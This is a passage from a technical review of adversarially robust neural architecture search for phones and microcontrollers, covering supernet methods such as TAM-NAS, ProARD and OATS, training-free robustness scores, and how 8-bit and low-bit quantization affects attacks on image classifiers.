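Even with denser training and recalculated statistics, inherited weights give only an approximate ranking. Guo, Zhang and colleagues tested their supernet on a public collection of 15,625 small architectures, each with a known accuracy after separate training. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.55, which means about 78% of pairs were in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The test covered only clean accuracy after ordinary training, and nobody has published the same measurement for TAM-NAS.

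### Retraining from scratch

The search ends with a front of undominated subnets. Xie and colleagues tried both fine-tuning the subnets' inherited weights and training them from scratch. Training from scratch gave much better results. The table shows its advantage in percentage points for subnets from three supernets trained with different attacks.

| Attack in supernet training | Clean, average | PGD-10 at 8/255, average | PGD-10 at 8/255, range |
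|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps, 8/255 | 11.5 | 8.4 | 2.0 to 12.6 |
| 10 steps, 4/255 | 9.6 | 5.4 | 1.8 to 8.9 |
| 2 steps, 8/255 | 17.1 | 9.0 | 0.3 to 16.3 |

They suggest that 20 epochs per sampled subnet left the inherited weights in poor condition. That would explain why fine-tuning started badly, but they fine-tuned with the same settings they used to train from scratch, including the high initial learning rate. It is unclear why this did not repair the weights.

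Xie and colleagues conclude that the supernet's role is to find a good architecture, not to supply good weights. The ranges in the table cast some doubt on how well it does the first, because the subnets gained unequally from retraining, which can change their order. In the last row, one subnet gained 0.3 points and another 16.3, and they report that the order changed greatly. In one front, the subnet with the lowest clean and robust errors after retraining had not stood out before.

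The supernet may still work as a rough filter, as long as the final choice is based on results after retraining. Xie and colleagues did not test the filter, which would have required retraining some of the subnets that the search rejected.

Later work tries to correct such approximate scores during the search. *Bi-fidelity Evolutionary Multiobjective Search for Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Architectures* (2022) scores candidates on part of the validation set and trains a surrogate model to predict a more reliable score. NSGA-II and similar algorithms can then treat this prediction as an extra objective. The paper mentions TAM-NAS as earlier work limited mainly to tiny networks.

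### Changing the attack that trains the supernet

Xie and colleagues repeated the whole process on CIFAR-10 with different training attacks for the supernet. For each supernet, they report the most robust of the retrained subnets from the front. Because they picked it by its final results, its figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

| Supernet training | Parameters | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 at 2/255 | PGD-10 at 8/255 |
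|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps, 8/255 | 1.75 million | 73.2% | 62.6% | 31.0% |
| 2 steps, 8/255 | 1.68 million | 76.5% | 66.6% | 31.8% |
| 1 step, 8/255 | 1.76 million | 73.2% | 62.5% | 29.4% |
| 10 steps, 6/255 | 1.68 million | 78.6% | 67.8% | 29.0% |
| 10 steps, 4/255 | 1.68 million | 75.8% | 62.6% | 20.3% |
| 10 steps, 2/255 | 1.66 million | 82.0% | 62.1% | 8.8% |

Training the supernet with two attack steps instead of ten led to a subnet that was 3.4 points more accurate on clean images and 0.8 points more robust at 8/255. Xie and colleagues conclude that an attack with few steps is enough for training the supernet, and perhaps better.

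The first part is plausible, since the results for one, two and ten steps are close. The evidence for an advantage is weak. Robustness did not change steadily with the number of steps, as the single-step subnet was the least robust of the three. Each result also comes from one supernet that trained on about 50 random subnets, so a second run with the same settings could easily produce a different architecture. On SVHN, five steps also did better than ten, with 90.5% clean and 54.7% robust accuracy at 8/255 compared with 87.3% and 50.9%, but each of these results also comes from a single supernet.

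The perturbation budget had a much larger effect. With a supernet trained at 2/255, the final subnet had 82.0% accuracy on clean images but only 8.8% under PGD-10 at 8/255. Xie and colleagues think that a supernet trained at too small a budget cannot prepare its subnets for stronger attacks, while too large a budget overloads it. They prefer training at 6/255, which gave better results than training at 8/255 on clean images and against attacks of up to 6/255, but was 2.0 points worse against attacks at 8/255.

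A simpler explanation may be that each final subnet was retrained at the same budget as its supernet. Xie and colleagues do not state the retraining budget. The final subnets start from random weights, so the supernet can affect them only through the choice of architecture, and a fall from 31.0% to 8.8% would be a very large effect for architecture alone. In Ou and colleagues' comparison of nine searched networks with the same training, all but one were within eight points of each other under AutoAttack. High clean accuracy with little robustness at 8/255 is also what one would expect if the subnet itself had been trained at 2/255. If so, these rows mostly compare subnets trained at different budgets, and show little about how to train a supernet.

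They also doubled the width of the supernet, using the single-step attack at 8/255. The best subnet then had 2.19 million parameters, 79.9% clean accuracy and 31.7% accuracy under PGD-10 at 8/255. Its clean accuracy was 6.7 points higher and its PGD-10 accuracy 2.4 points higher than those of the subnet from the standard-width supernet, with 24% more parameters. Supernets four and eight times the original width were too hard to train.

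### Robust blocks early, tiny blocks late

Xie and colleagues counted the blocks and widths in their ten best CIFAR-10 subnets. Blocks with attention were common in the first four positions, and tiny blocks were common in the last eight. The first three blocks were usually wide, and the widths then declined to the narrowest settings at the end. From these counts they derive the rule that robust or mixed blocks and wide layers should come early, and tiny blocks and narrow layers late. They suggest that the early blocks can weaken a pixel-level perturbation before it spreads through the network.

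The evidence is stronger for widths than for blocks. All ten subnets had the same width ratio in the last place, but more than half of them had the same block in only one of the 16 places. Some agreement may also come from shared ancestry, because crossover and mutation copy most choices from parents to children.

The boundary between tiny and mixed blocks is unclear too. Xie and colleagues number the blocks from 0 to 21 and call blocks 0 to 7 tiny, but their list shows attention in blocks 6 and 7.

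Parameter count may explain part of the pattern. The last group has four times as many channels as the first, so a 1 × 1 convolution there has about 16 times as many weights. Minimising parameters therefore favours narrow blocks late in the network, even if width matters equally everywhere. However, other evidence suggests narrow late layers are harmless or helpful. Huang, Wang and colleagues shrank the last stage of several networks without making them less robust, though they narrowed the whole stage, not just the inside of its blocks.

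The objective also does not account for the extra computation that attention needs early in the network. Comparing every position with every other takes 256 × 256 = 65,536 comparisons on a 16 × 16 map but only 16 × 16 = 256 on a 4 × 4 map. These comparisons add no parameters, so the objective distinguishes early attention from late attention only by the weights in its convolutions. On a phone, the early blocks could be much slower than the later ones.

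To test the rule, Xie and colleagues built a network, Lego-Net, from the most common block and width at each position, and compared it with the best subnet from the double-width supernet.

| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best searched subnet | 2.19 million | 79.9% | 31.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lego-Net | 2.15 million | 80.5% | 35.0% |
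| SVHN | Best searched subnet | 2.17 million | 91.9% | 57.4% |
| SVHN | Lego-Net | 2.16 million | 92.8% | 61.9% |

Lego-Net dominates the searched subnet on both datasets, with gains of 3.3 and 4.5 points in robust accuracy. This is encouraging for the choices it combines, but it only partly tests the rule. Xie and colleagues built one Lego-Net per dataset and did not build a network with the reverse order, with tiny blocks first and robust blocks last. They also changed blocks and widths together, so either could account for the gain. A network with the same widths and only tiny blocks would have shown whether attention was necessary.

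Lego-Net uses only blocks and widths from the search space, yet simply counting common choices produced a better network than NSGA-II did. This is further evidence that inherited weights were a poor basis for picking the best subnets.

### Size, percentages and the choice of attack

Xie and colleagues conclude that robustness may not depend closely on model size, contrary to Mądry and colleagues. They base this on comparisons such as one in which a subnet with 1.68 million parameters was slightly more robust than one with 1.75 million. That 4% difference in size is far too small to test the claim. At the rate in Huang, Wang and colleagues' scaling experiment, it would change robust accuracy by about 0.1 points, which any change in architecture or training could hide.

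The journal version reports the same finding on SVHN, but its SVHN table repeats the CIFAR-10 figures for the baseline. With the correct baseline, which appears elsewhere in the paper, the two SVHN subnets differ in size by 5%. The subnets in the double-width experiment differed more in size, and the larger one was better on both measures.

The text also gives many gains as relative percentages, which look larger than the same gains in points.

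| Comparison on CIFAR-10 | Gain as reported | Accuracies | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supernet with 2 steps instead of 10, PGD-10 at 2/255 | 6.4% | 62.6% to 66.6% | 4.0 |
| Supernet at 4/255 instead of 2/255, PGD-10 at 8/255 | 146.2% | 8.8% to 20.3% | 11.4 |
| Lego-Net instead of best searched subnet, PGD-10 at 8/255 | 10.36% | 31.7% to 35.0% | 3.3 |
| Lego-Net instead of RobNet-small, clean | 3.1% | 78.1% to 80.5% | 2.4 |

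The 146.2% is wrong even as a relative figure, because going from 8.8% to 20.3% is an increase of about 130%.

The comparison with RobNet-small contains another such error. According to the journal version, Lego-Net is 104.7% smaller, which is impossible because a 100% reduction would leave no parameters. Lego-Net has 2.15 million parameters and RobNet-small has 4.41 million, so Lego-Net is 51% smaller. The 104.7% is how much larger RobNet-small is than Lego-Net.

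RobNet-small is also far more robust, with 48.3% accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255 compared with 35.0% for Lego-Net. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a larger Lego-Net would do better. Size is unlikely to explain the 13-point gap, because Huang, Wang and colleagues' smallest network has half as many parameters as Lego-Net but did better than RobNet-small under PGD-20. Training may explain more of the gap, since RobNet-small was trained on seven-step PGD images, while Lego-Net was trained with YOPO and a low TRADES weight.

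Xie and colleagues also argue that real attacks probably use smaller budgets than 8/255. At 2/255, Lego-Net had 70.7% accuracy under PGD-100, 9.8 points below its clean accuracy. They describe this as a gap of 14%, again in relative terms, and call it better than RobNet-small's, but their table has no result for RobNet-small at 2/255.

All the robust accuracies in both versions were measured with PGD. Increasing the attack from 10 to 50 steps at 8/255 lowered Lego-Net's accuracy only from 35.0% to 34.4%, so even more steps would probably reduce it only slightly. A different attack might reduce it further, as AutoAttack did for ABanditNAS-10, but nobody has published an AutoAttack result for a TAM-NAS network.

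## Reusing one robust supernet for many devices

TAM-NAS used its supernet only to choose an architecture, and Xie and colleagues then trained the chosen network from scratch. A manufacturer with 50 different devices would have to do at least that final training 50 times. If the subnets worked well with their inherited weights, one training run could serve every device.

A search also has to test its candidates under attack, which is slow even without retraining. *HERCULES* (Gambella, Pittorino and Roveri, 2026), a survey of architecture search for constrained hardware, lists three ways to avoid training every candidate in full: sharing weights, predicting the results with a second model, and scoring untrained networks. ProARD combines the first two.

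### Training subnets that need no retraining

Mousavi and colleagues built ProARD (progressive adversarial robustness distillation) around a supernet that can shrink in three ways. In the ResNet version, a stage can drop blocks (depth), a block can have fewer output channels (width), and its middle layer can have fewer channels (expansion). The MobileNet version varies the filter size (3, 5 or 7 pixels) instead of the width.

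With three widths and three expansions, each block has nine variants. A stage of two, three or four blocks has 9² + 9³ + 9⁴ = 7,371 variants, and five such stages give 7,371⁵, or about 2 × 10¹⁹ networks. Training proceeds from large networks to small ones.

1. Train the largest network with TRADES for 300 epochs. It becomes the teacher.
2. For 120 epochs, draw students that differ only in width (or filter size) and train them to match the teacher's soft labels, using the RSLAD loss.
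3. For another 120 epochs, vary the depth as well.
4. For a final 120 epochs, vary all three.

The students share their weights with the teacher, so no separate large network is needed. The gradual order was essential. When Mousavi and colleagues instead drew students at random from the whole range, the most accurate of 2,000 ResNet students was about 13 points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images than a ResNet-50 trained alone. A likely reason is that every update to a small student also changes weights that larger students use. In the gradual version, most of these weights already work well by the time training begins on the smallest students.

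Compared with random sampling, ProARD raised the best clean accuracy in the ResNet supernet by 13 points and the best robust accuracy by 14. In the MobileNet supernet, the gains were 10 and 5 points. The training order therefore matters, but random sampling is a weak baseline. An engineer would want to compare a ProARD subnet with a network trained separately for the same device.

### Predicting accuracy and choosing a subnet

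Choosing a subnet for a device requires knowing how accurate and robust each candidate is. Mousavi and colleagues measured the accuracy of 2,000 subnets on clean images and under PGD-20 at 8/255, then trained a small fully connected network to predict both accuracies from each subnet's widths, depths and expansions. On 300 other subnets, the root-mean-square error was about 0.7 percentage points for each accuracy.

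The predictor is accurate enough to reject poor candidates but not to pick the best of several good ones. If its errors are independent and normally distributed, it will correctly order two subnets whose robust accuracies differ by one point about 84% of the time, and two that differ by 0.3 points about 62% of the time. A search also tends to select subnets whose accuracy the predictor overestimates, which is a good reason to measure the finalists directly.

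NSGA-II then runs for 100 generations, using the predicted clean and robust accuracies as objectives and rejecting any subnet above a FLOPs limit. This search requires no training or attacks. For another device, an engineer changes the limit and reruns the search.

Unlike a TAM-NAS subnet, a ProARD subnet runs on the device with its inherited weights, so the predictor was trained on the accuracies that subnets have when deployed.

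The next table pairs each selected subnet with a network that Mousavi and colleagues distilled separately from a WideResNet-34-10 teacher. They describe the two networks in each pair as having equal FLOPs.

| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV3, separate | 4.2 million | 81.2% | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNet subnet | 5.3 million | 80.6% | 50.9% |
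| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, separate | 23.5 million | 86.0% | 52.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet subnet | 24.9 million | 87.0% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV3, separate | 4.3 million | 54.9% | 28.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNet subnet | 5.4 million | 55.3% | 27.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, separate | 23.7 million | 55.3% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet subnet | 27.2 million | 60.1% | 25.9% |

For mobile-sized networks, the two approaches perform about equally well. The MobileNet subnet is slightly less accurate and slightly more robust on CIFAR-10, and the reverse on CIFAR-100. All four differences are less than one point, and the subnets have 25% more parameters. Mousavi and colleagues count the extra parameters as an advantage because they add capacity at the same FLOPs, but they also take up storage. Equal performance is still a good result for a subnet that shares its weights with so many others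 and had a much smaller teacher. The attacks were FGSM and PGD-20, so neither approach has an AutoAttack result.

### How much computation the supernet saves

ProARD's main benefit for small networks is therefore that it reduces training computation. Mousavi and colleagues report a 60-fold saving for 50 devices, which seems too high. Fifty separate runs take 50 times as much computation as one, so a 60-fold saving would mean that training the whole supernet took only 50/60, or 0.83, of the computation for a single separate network. But the supernet trains for 660 epochs. The figure might be right if every separate run included training its own WideResNet teacher, but one teacher could serve all 50 students.

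A rough estimate gives a smaller saving. If each separate student trains for 300 epochs, 50 of them need 15,000 epochs, about 23 times as many as the supernet. The predictor adds to the supernet's computation, because attacking 2,000 subnets with PGD-20 on 10,000 images each would take 400 million gradient computations, as many as about 730 epochs of training with a ten-step attack. With these included, the saving is about 11-fold, and the supernet needs less computation than separate training from the fifth device onwards. Measuring the subnets on fewer images would increase the saving. Someone with only one or two devices would do better to distil the networks separately.

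### Changing the balance at run time

With ProARD, an engineer's choice of subnet fixes the balance between clean and robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues' once-for-all adversarial training instead makes the balance an input to the network, so a user can change it after installation. Their example is an autonomous machine that puts more weight on robustness in unfamiliar surroundings.

Call this input s, a number from 0 to 1. For each training image, the method draws a value of s and uses it twice, as an input to the network f and as a weight in the loss:

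(1 − s) · L(f(x, s), y) + s · max over δ, with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε, of L(f(x + δ, s), y)

Setting s = 0 gives ordinary training, and s = 1 gives the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues. Because the network receives s as an input, it can learn to behave differently at each value.

The setting s acts through a conditioning layer after every batch-normalisation layer. Two small networks turn s into a multiplier γ and an offset β for each channel, and the channel's values h become γ·h + β. Suppose one channel detects a faint texture that is useful on clean images but easy for an attacker to reverse. Training could give it a multiplier of 1 at s = 0 and 0.1 at s = 1, which would almost switch it off when robustness matters most.

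With conditioning layers alone, the method failed. On SVHN, moving s from 0.1 to 1 barely changed the results, with robust accuracy staying between 61.8% and 62.6% and clean accuracy below 94%. Wang and colleagues traced the problem to the averages and variances used in batch normalisation. In networks trained separately at different settings, these statistics overlapped for all values of s above 0 but were quite different at 0. No single set suited both kinds of training, so the team gave every layer two sets, one for s = 0 and one for all other settings.

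A single WideResNet-16-8, with about 11 million parameters, then covered a wide range of trade-offs between clean accuracy and robustness on SVHN. Its most robust setting gave 94.4% clean accuracy and 62.2% accuracy under PGD-7 at 8/255, while its most accurate setting gave 97.1% and 37.3%. Over most of the range, including at values of s not used in training, it did about as well as networks trained separately for each setting.

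The adjustable setting is useful only if the device can detect when to change it. If an attack comes while the network is at its most accurate setting, its robust accuracy is 37%, not 62%.

### Adding width, and the storage it takes

OATS, the slimmable version of the method, also lets the user change the network's width. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 at full, three-quarter and half width. Only the half-width network, with roughly 5.3 million parameters, counts as mobile-sized. At each training step, they attacked every width separately, added up the gradients and updated the shared weights. Computation grows roughly with the square of the width, so a step takes about 1 + 0.56 + 0.25 = 1.8 times as much computation as training the full network alone.

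Each width needs its own normalisation statistics for each kind of training, so each original normalisation layer becomes six. At all three widths, the results were close to those of a slimmable network trained for one fixed balance between clean accuracy and robustness. At three-quarter width, the most robust setting was 0.7 points better than that network on clean images and 1.3 points better under attack.

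Adjustable networks can need considerably more storage than ordinary ones. In *Sparse Mixture Once-for-All Adversarial Training*, Kundu, Sundaresan and colleagues (2023) compared several methods using a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 and found that once-for-all adversarial training used 1.47 times the usual number of parameters. Their own method, SMART, has separate paths for the clean and robust settings. Both paths use all the weights in the early layers but set half of those in the later layers to zero. The robust path also adds scaled random noise to its weights. The table gives the results at the two ends of the range.

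| Method | Parameters relative to ResNet-34 | Clean setting: clean / PGD | Robust setting: clean / PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 1 for each setting | 94.8% / 0.8% | 87.4% / 55.7% |
| Once-for-all adversarial training | 1.47 | 92.8% / 21.7% | 88.2% / 53.7% |
| SMART | 0.54 | 95.3% / 19.4% | 89.0% / 57.8% |

In this test, once-for-all adversarial training was about two points worse than the separate networks on the measure that each setting favours, while SMART was better than them on both measures. However, SMART's figure of 0.54 times the original parameters appears to count only one path. The two paths share a quarter of the later weights and together use three quarters of them, so a device that switches between settings would have to store about 0.77 times the original parameters. The noise is another reason for caution, because PGD can overstate robustness if a network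 draws new noise for every gradient computation.

*SOLAR* (Tareen, Fan and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem with sharing parts of a supernet. In OATS, subnets of all widths use the same output layer, which turns the final features into class scores. Narrow and wide subnets produce differently distributed features, so updates that suit one width can harm another. SOLAR gives each subnet its own output layer and shares the rest of the supernet among them. A subnet needs no extra computation because it still uses only one output layer.

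Tareen and colleagues trained supernets with four or eight widths and compared them with OATS under PGD-7 at 8/255. The table shows the largest gain by any subnet on each dataset. STL-10 is a small set of larger photographs in ten classes.

| Dataset | Largest gain, clean accuracy | Largest gain, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 1.3 points | 9.0 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.7 points | 7.7 points |
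| STL-10 | 1.7 points | 2.7 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.8 points | 1.3 points |

The smallest SVHN subnet, at one eighth of the full width, takes up 387 kilobytes. Its best clean accuracy was 94.0% and its best robust accuracy was 53.1%, which are 0.6 and 1.6 points higher than with OATS. The two accuracies may come from different settings of s. Very narrow subnets may therefore be worth keeping, at least on an easy dataset, although Wang and colleagues had given up on quarter width for their ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10.

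The evidence for phone networks is less direct. Tareen and colleagues tested MobileNetV2 only with ordinary training, so it is an open question whether separate output layers would also make it more robust. On CIFAR-10, separate layers raised its clean accuracy by 1.3 to 2.7 points across 16 widths. The advantage remained after fine-tuning, when the subnet at one eighth width had 89.6% clean accuracy with its own output layer and 87.2% with a shared one. On CIFAR-100, with eight widths, the change ranged from a loss of 0.1 points to a gain of 1.0.

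The extra layers are small. They increase the MobileNetV2 supernet from 2.35 to 2.40 million parameters with eight widths, and from 3.28 to 3.68 million with 64. Most of the growth from 2.35 to 3.68 million comes from the separate normalisation layers, which the shared-output version also needs.

### Scoring networks before training

A supernet still takes hundreds of epochs to train. Training-free scores, or zero-cost proxies, are meant to rank architectures using their random initial weights, often with a single forward and backward pass. One such score, jacov, measures how differently an untrained network responds to different images, on the theory that a network with more distinct responses can tell them apart more easily.

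This works well for clean accuracy. *CoRA-NAS* (2026) combines several scores by rank. On NAS-Bench-201, the collection of small architectures on which Guo, Zhang and colleagues tested their supernet, the combined ranking has an average Spearman rank correlation of 0.93 with accuracy after ordinary training. The scores take 10 to 700 milliseconds to compute per architecture.

Robust accuracy is harder to predict. Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper (2023), in *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies*, tested 15 scores on the 6,466 distinct architectures in the collection. They trained a random forest, a standard prediction method, on 80% of the architectures and tested it on the rest. The table shows how much of the variation in accuracy it explained (R²) on CIFAR-10, with all 15 scores and with only the most important one. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the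 average. The attack budget was 1/255.

| Accuracy to predict | All 15 scores | Best single score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| FGSM | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| PGD | 0.65 | −0.31 |
| Square Attack | 0.75 | 0.16 |

The best single score for PGD was jacov, and it was worse than guessing the average. It did much better on a reduced version of ImageNet, with 0.58 for PGD and 0.61 for clean accuracy, so how well a score works depends on the dataset. Individual scores also had weaker rank correlations with accuracy under stronger attacks. The combined predictor is more reliable, but it isn't really training-free, because it learned from more than 5,000 architectures that had already been trained and attacked.

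These results also concern networks without adversarial training. Feng, Ou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Zero-Cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* that stronger attacks push the robust accuracy of such networks close to zero, which leaves too little difference between them to rank them well. NERO-Net also resisted FGSM better than its starting network before adversarial training but was less robust afterwards. A useful score should therefore predict robustness after adversarial training.

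Some newer scores measure robustness more directly. *Generalizable Lightweight Proxy for Robust NAS against Diverse Perturbations* (2023) introduced CRoZe, which compares an untrained network on clean images with a more robust counterpart on perturbed ones. After a single update of each, it measures how similar their features, weights and gradients are. The older CLEVER score samples gradients around an image to estimate the smallest perturbation that could change a network's prediction. It applies to a trained network, so it can replace running an attack but doesn't remove the need for training.

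Feng and colleagues wanted a score that needs no perturbed images. For an untrained network, it is

R = −exp(K · t) · ‖(g(x + h·z) − g(x)) / h‖

and a higher value, closer to zero, should mean a more robust network. The second factor measures curvature. Here g(x) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, z is the direction of its signs, and h is a small step. If the gradient changes quickly along z, the loss can rise more steeply than the first gradient suggests. In the first factor, t stands for training time, and K measures how similarly different images would change the network's weights. A network with K·t = 0.5 and a curvature of 4 scores −6.6, while one with K·t = 1 and a curvature of 3 scores −8.2, so the first ranks higher despite its greater curvature.

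The derivation starts from an upper bound on adversarial loss, but two of its steps are not proven for untrained networks. One replaces a quantity measured on perturbed images with the same quantity on clean images and reverses the sign, partly because Feng and colleagues observed that the clean quantity rises with clean accuracy and falls with robust accuracy. The other requires the loss gradient to line up with the direction of greatest curvature. On a scale where 1 is perfect alignment, they cite 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning and 0.43 before it, yet they calculate the score before any training.

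As a practical test, they scored 1,000 random architectures from the DARTS search space and adversarially trained the one with the highest score. The table compares its results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with those of architectures chosen by other methods. GradNorm and SynFlow score architectures for clean accuracy without training them, while PDARTS uses training in its search for clean accuracy.

| Selected by | Parameters | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Search time (GPU days) |
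|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynFlow | 5.1 million | 77.1% | 42.5% | 0.1 |
| GradNorm | 4.7 million | 81.6% | 46.7% | 0.1 |
| CRoZe | 5.5 million | 84.3% | 48.1% | 0.2 |
| PDARTS | 3.4 million | 85.4% | 48.5% | 0.3 |
| Feng and colleagues' score | 3.4 million | 85.6% | 50.0% | 0.017 |

The search took about 25 minutes, or 1.5 seconds per architecture. The new network was 1.5 points more robust than PDARTS and about as accurate on clean images. This is the fairest comparison, because PDARTS has the same number of parameters and almost the same FLOPs. Feng and colleagues copied the results for the other three training-free scores from the CRoZe paper, so differences in training may explain part of those gaps. They also list 69.2% accuracy for their network under PGD-7 but only 60.2% under FGSM, so the PGD-7 test probably used different settings. AutoAttack is therefore the safer measure.

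Feng and colleagues built Tiny-RobustBench, a collection of adversarially trained networks, to test the ranking itself. They report that their score correlated more strongly with robust accuracy than any other training-free score they compared.

Such scores may partly measure size. In the tests by Lukasik and colleagues, parameter count and FLOPs were among the measures most strongly correlated with accuracy, both clean and under attack. Yang and colleagues found that searching with their TRNAS score tends to select convolutions over pooling, which adds parameters. A search for phone networks should therefore compare scores only among architectures of similar size, or it may gain robustness by adding the parameters it was meant to save.

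## What changes when the network runs on a device

Nearly all the accuracies so far come from networks running in floating point on a graphics processor. Engineers convert a network's weights and activations (the outputs of its layers) to small integers before putting it on a microcontroller, and often before putting it on a phone. This conversion, called quantization, can change which attacks succeed. The device also affects how much time and energy the network uses, and anyone who owns the device may be able to copy the weights.

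### How rounding enlarges or hides a perturbation

A number stored in n bits can take 2ⁿ values. For an activation x between 0 and 1, one common rule rounds to the nearest of these levels:

Q(x) = round((2ⁿ − 1) · x) / (2ⁿ − 1)

With 4 bits, the levels are 1/15, or 0.067, apart. Suppose a perturbation raises an activation by 0.01. If the activation goes from 0.47 to 0.48, both values round to 0.467 and the change disappears. If it goes from 0.495 to 0.505, the rounded value jumps from 0.467 to 0.533, and the change becomes nearly seven times as large.

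For activations at random positions, the two effects cancel on average, because only about 15% of such changes cross a rounding threshold. But an attacker can look for perturbations that cross many thresholds at once. The next layer adds up the resulting jumps, which can push its own activations across thresholds, so the perturbation may keep growing from layer to layer. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre, 2019) cites experiments by Lin, Gan and Han in which quantization removed or enlarged a perturbation, depending on the perturbation's size and the number of bits. With 8 bits, the levels are 0.004 apart, so a change of 0.01 comes out as 0.008 or 0.012.

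Rounding also interferes with the gradient. The rounded output is constant between thresholds, so its slope is zero there, and the slope is undefined at each threshold. An attack that differentiates the rounded network therefore has no direction to follow, even though adversarial examples still exist, which is called gradient masking. An attacker can avoid it with the straight-through estimator, which keeps the rounding when computing the output but ignores it when computing the gradient. Researchers use the same method to train networks with very few bits.

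### Measurements at 1 to 4 bits

Bernhard and colleagues trained convolutional networks at several precisions on CIFAR-10, without adversarial training. The table shows the networks' accuracy when both weights and activations are quantized. BIM (PGD without the random start) and SPSA had a perturbation budget of 0.03, or about 8/255. Carlini–Wagner and ZOO search for a perturbation with a small Euclidean length.

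| Attack | Full precision | 1 bit | 2 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 79% | 87% | 88% |
| BIM | 7% | 66% | 6% | 6% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 3% | 11% | 6% | 5% |
| SPSA | 0% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| ZOO | 0% | 56% | 83% | 73% |

ZOO estimates the gradient by moving one pixel slightly up and then slightly down. In a quantized network, often either both moves give the same output and the estimate is zero, or one move crosses a threshold and the estimate is enormous. Testing the 4-bit network only with ZOO would therefore make it look robust. SPSA doesn't use the network's gradients either, but its estimates are less affected by these jumps, and it made the network misclassify every image. When Bernhard and colleagues quantized only the weights, ZOO also reduced accuracy to 0% at every precision, so the masking comes from rounding the activations.

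The 1-bit network was somewhat harder to attack, but its clean accuracy was ten percentage points lower. Its accuracy was 66% under the BIM attack but only 11% under the Carlini–Wagner attack.

Adversarial images computed on one of these networks often failed to fool another with a different number of bits. The gradients of the two networks were nearly perpendicular, and rounding could cancel what remained of the perturbation. But each network was trained separately, which may explain some of the difference.

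Bernhard and colleagues tried to use this as a defence by combining the full-precision network with the four quantized ones and accepting a prediction only when at least four of the five agreed. The ensemble answered 87% of clean CIFAR-10 images, with 90% accuracy on those. Of the Carlini–Wagner images computed on the full-precision network, 60% either failed to fool the ensemble or were rejected. The five networks together need about 42 bits per weight, more than five times as many as a single 8-bit network, which is a lot of memory for a small device.

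### Measurements at 8 bits

Phones and microcontrollers mostly run networks at 8-bit precision, where adversarial perturbations transfer much more easily. In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) tested two networks from MLPerf Tiny, a standard benchmark for microcontrollers: a small ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a quarter-width MobileNet for Visual Wake Words, the task of detecting whether a picture contains a person. They computed perturbations of up to 8/255 on substitute networks that imitate the deployed ones, then applied them to 8-bit and 32-bit versions of the deployed networks.

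| Task | Attack | 8-bit accuracy | 32-bit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | 85.3% | 84.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 50.0% | 51.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 38.0% | 40.2% |
| Visual Wake Words | none | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Visual Wake Words | FGSM | 73.4% | 75.5% |
| Visual Wake Words | PGD | 75.7% | 74.4% |

The attacks used 1,000 test images, so each accuracy has a sampling error of up to about 1.6 points, and none of the differences between the two precisions is clear. Huckelberry and colleagues nevertheless describe their attack as specific to quantized hardware, because other attacks do badly there. They reproduce earlier measurements by Costa and Pinto, in which the L∞ version of Square Attack left the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network with 82.3% accuracy and the 32-bit network with 6.1%. These results suggest that 8-bit rounding blocks some attacks but does little to make the network itself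 more robust.

This matters for testing because Square Attack is the part of AutoAttack that works without gradients. Running AutoAttack directly on an 8-bit network could therefore overstate the network's robustness. A safer test would add attacks that use straight-through gradients and perturbations computed on the floating-point version, and would count an image as broken if any attack succeeds.

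Neither study quantized an adversarially trained network, so neither measured how much robust accuracy a searched network keeps after quantization. Many searched networks differ from their rivals by only a point or two, so quantization could change their ranking.

### Why operation counts predict time and energy poorly

Ma and colleagues showed with grouped convolutions that memory traffic can slow a network down even when its FLOPs stay the same. For a feature map of 16 × 16 positions with 128 channels, a 3 × 3 depthwise convolution needs 0.29 million multiply-adds and moves about 67,000 inputs, outputs and weights, if each value moves only once. The 1 × 1 convolution that follows it needs 4.2 million multiply-adds but moves only about 82,000 values. The depthwise layer has 7% of the 1 × 1 layer's operations but 81% of its memory traffic. On a chip that spends most of its time waiting for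 memory, the two layers would take almost the same time. Bernhard and colleagues point out that energy use also rises with memory access. The parameter count is no better a guide than FLOPs, since it leaves out the activations.

Speed also depends on the rest of the device. Huckelberry and colleagues timed their 8-bit networks on three microcontroller boards with the same camera. Based on their figures, the ResNet took about 245, 130 and 36 milliseconds per image, so it ran almost seven times as fast on the fastest board as on the slowest. The MobileNet took about 158 milliseconds on the slowest board, a third less than the ResNet. On the fastest board, both took 36 milliseconds because the camera delivers at most 30 images per second. A search that made the network smaller would not have made it faster on that board, and might have made it less robust.

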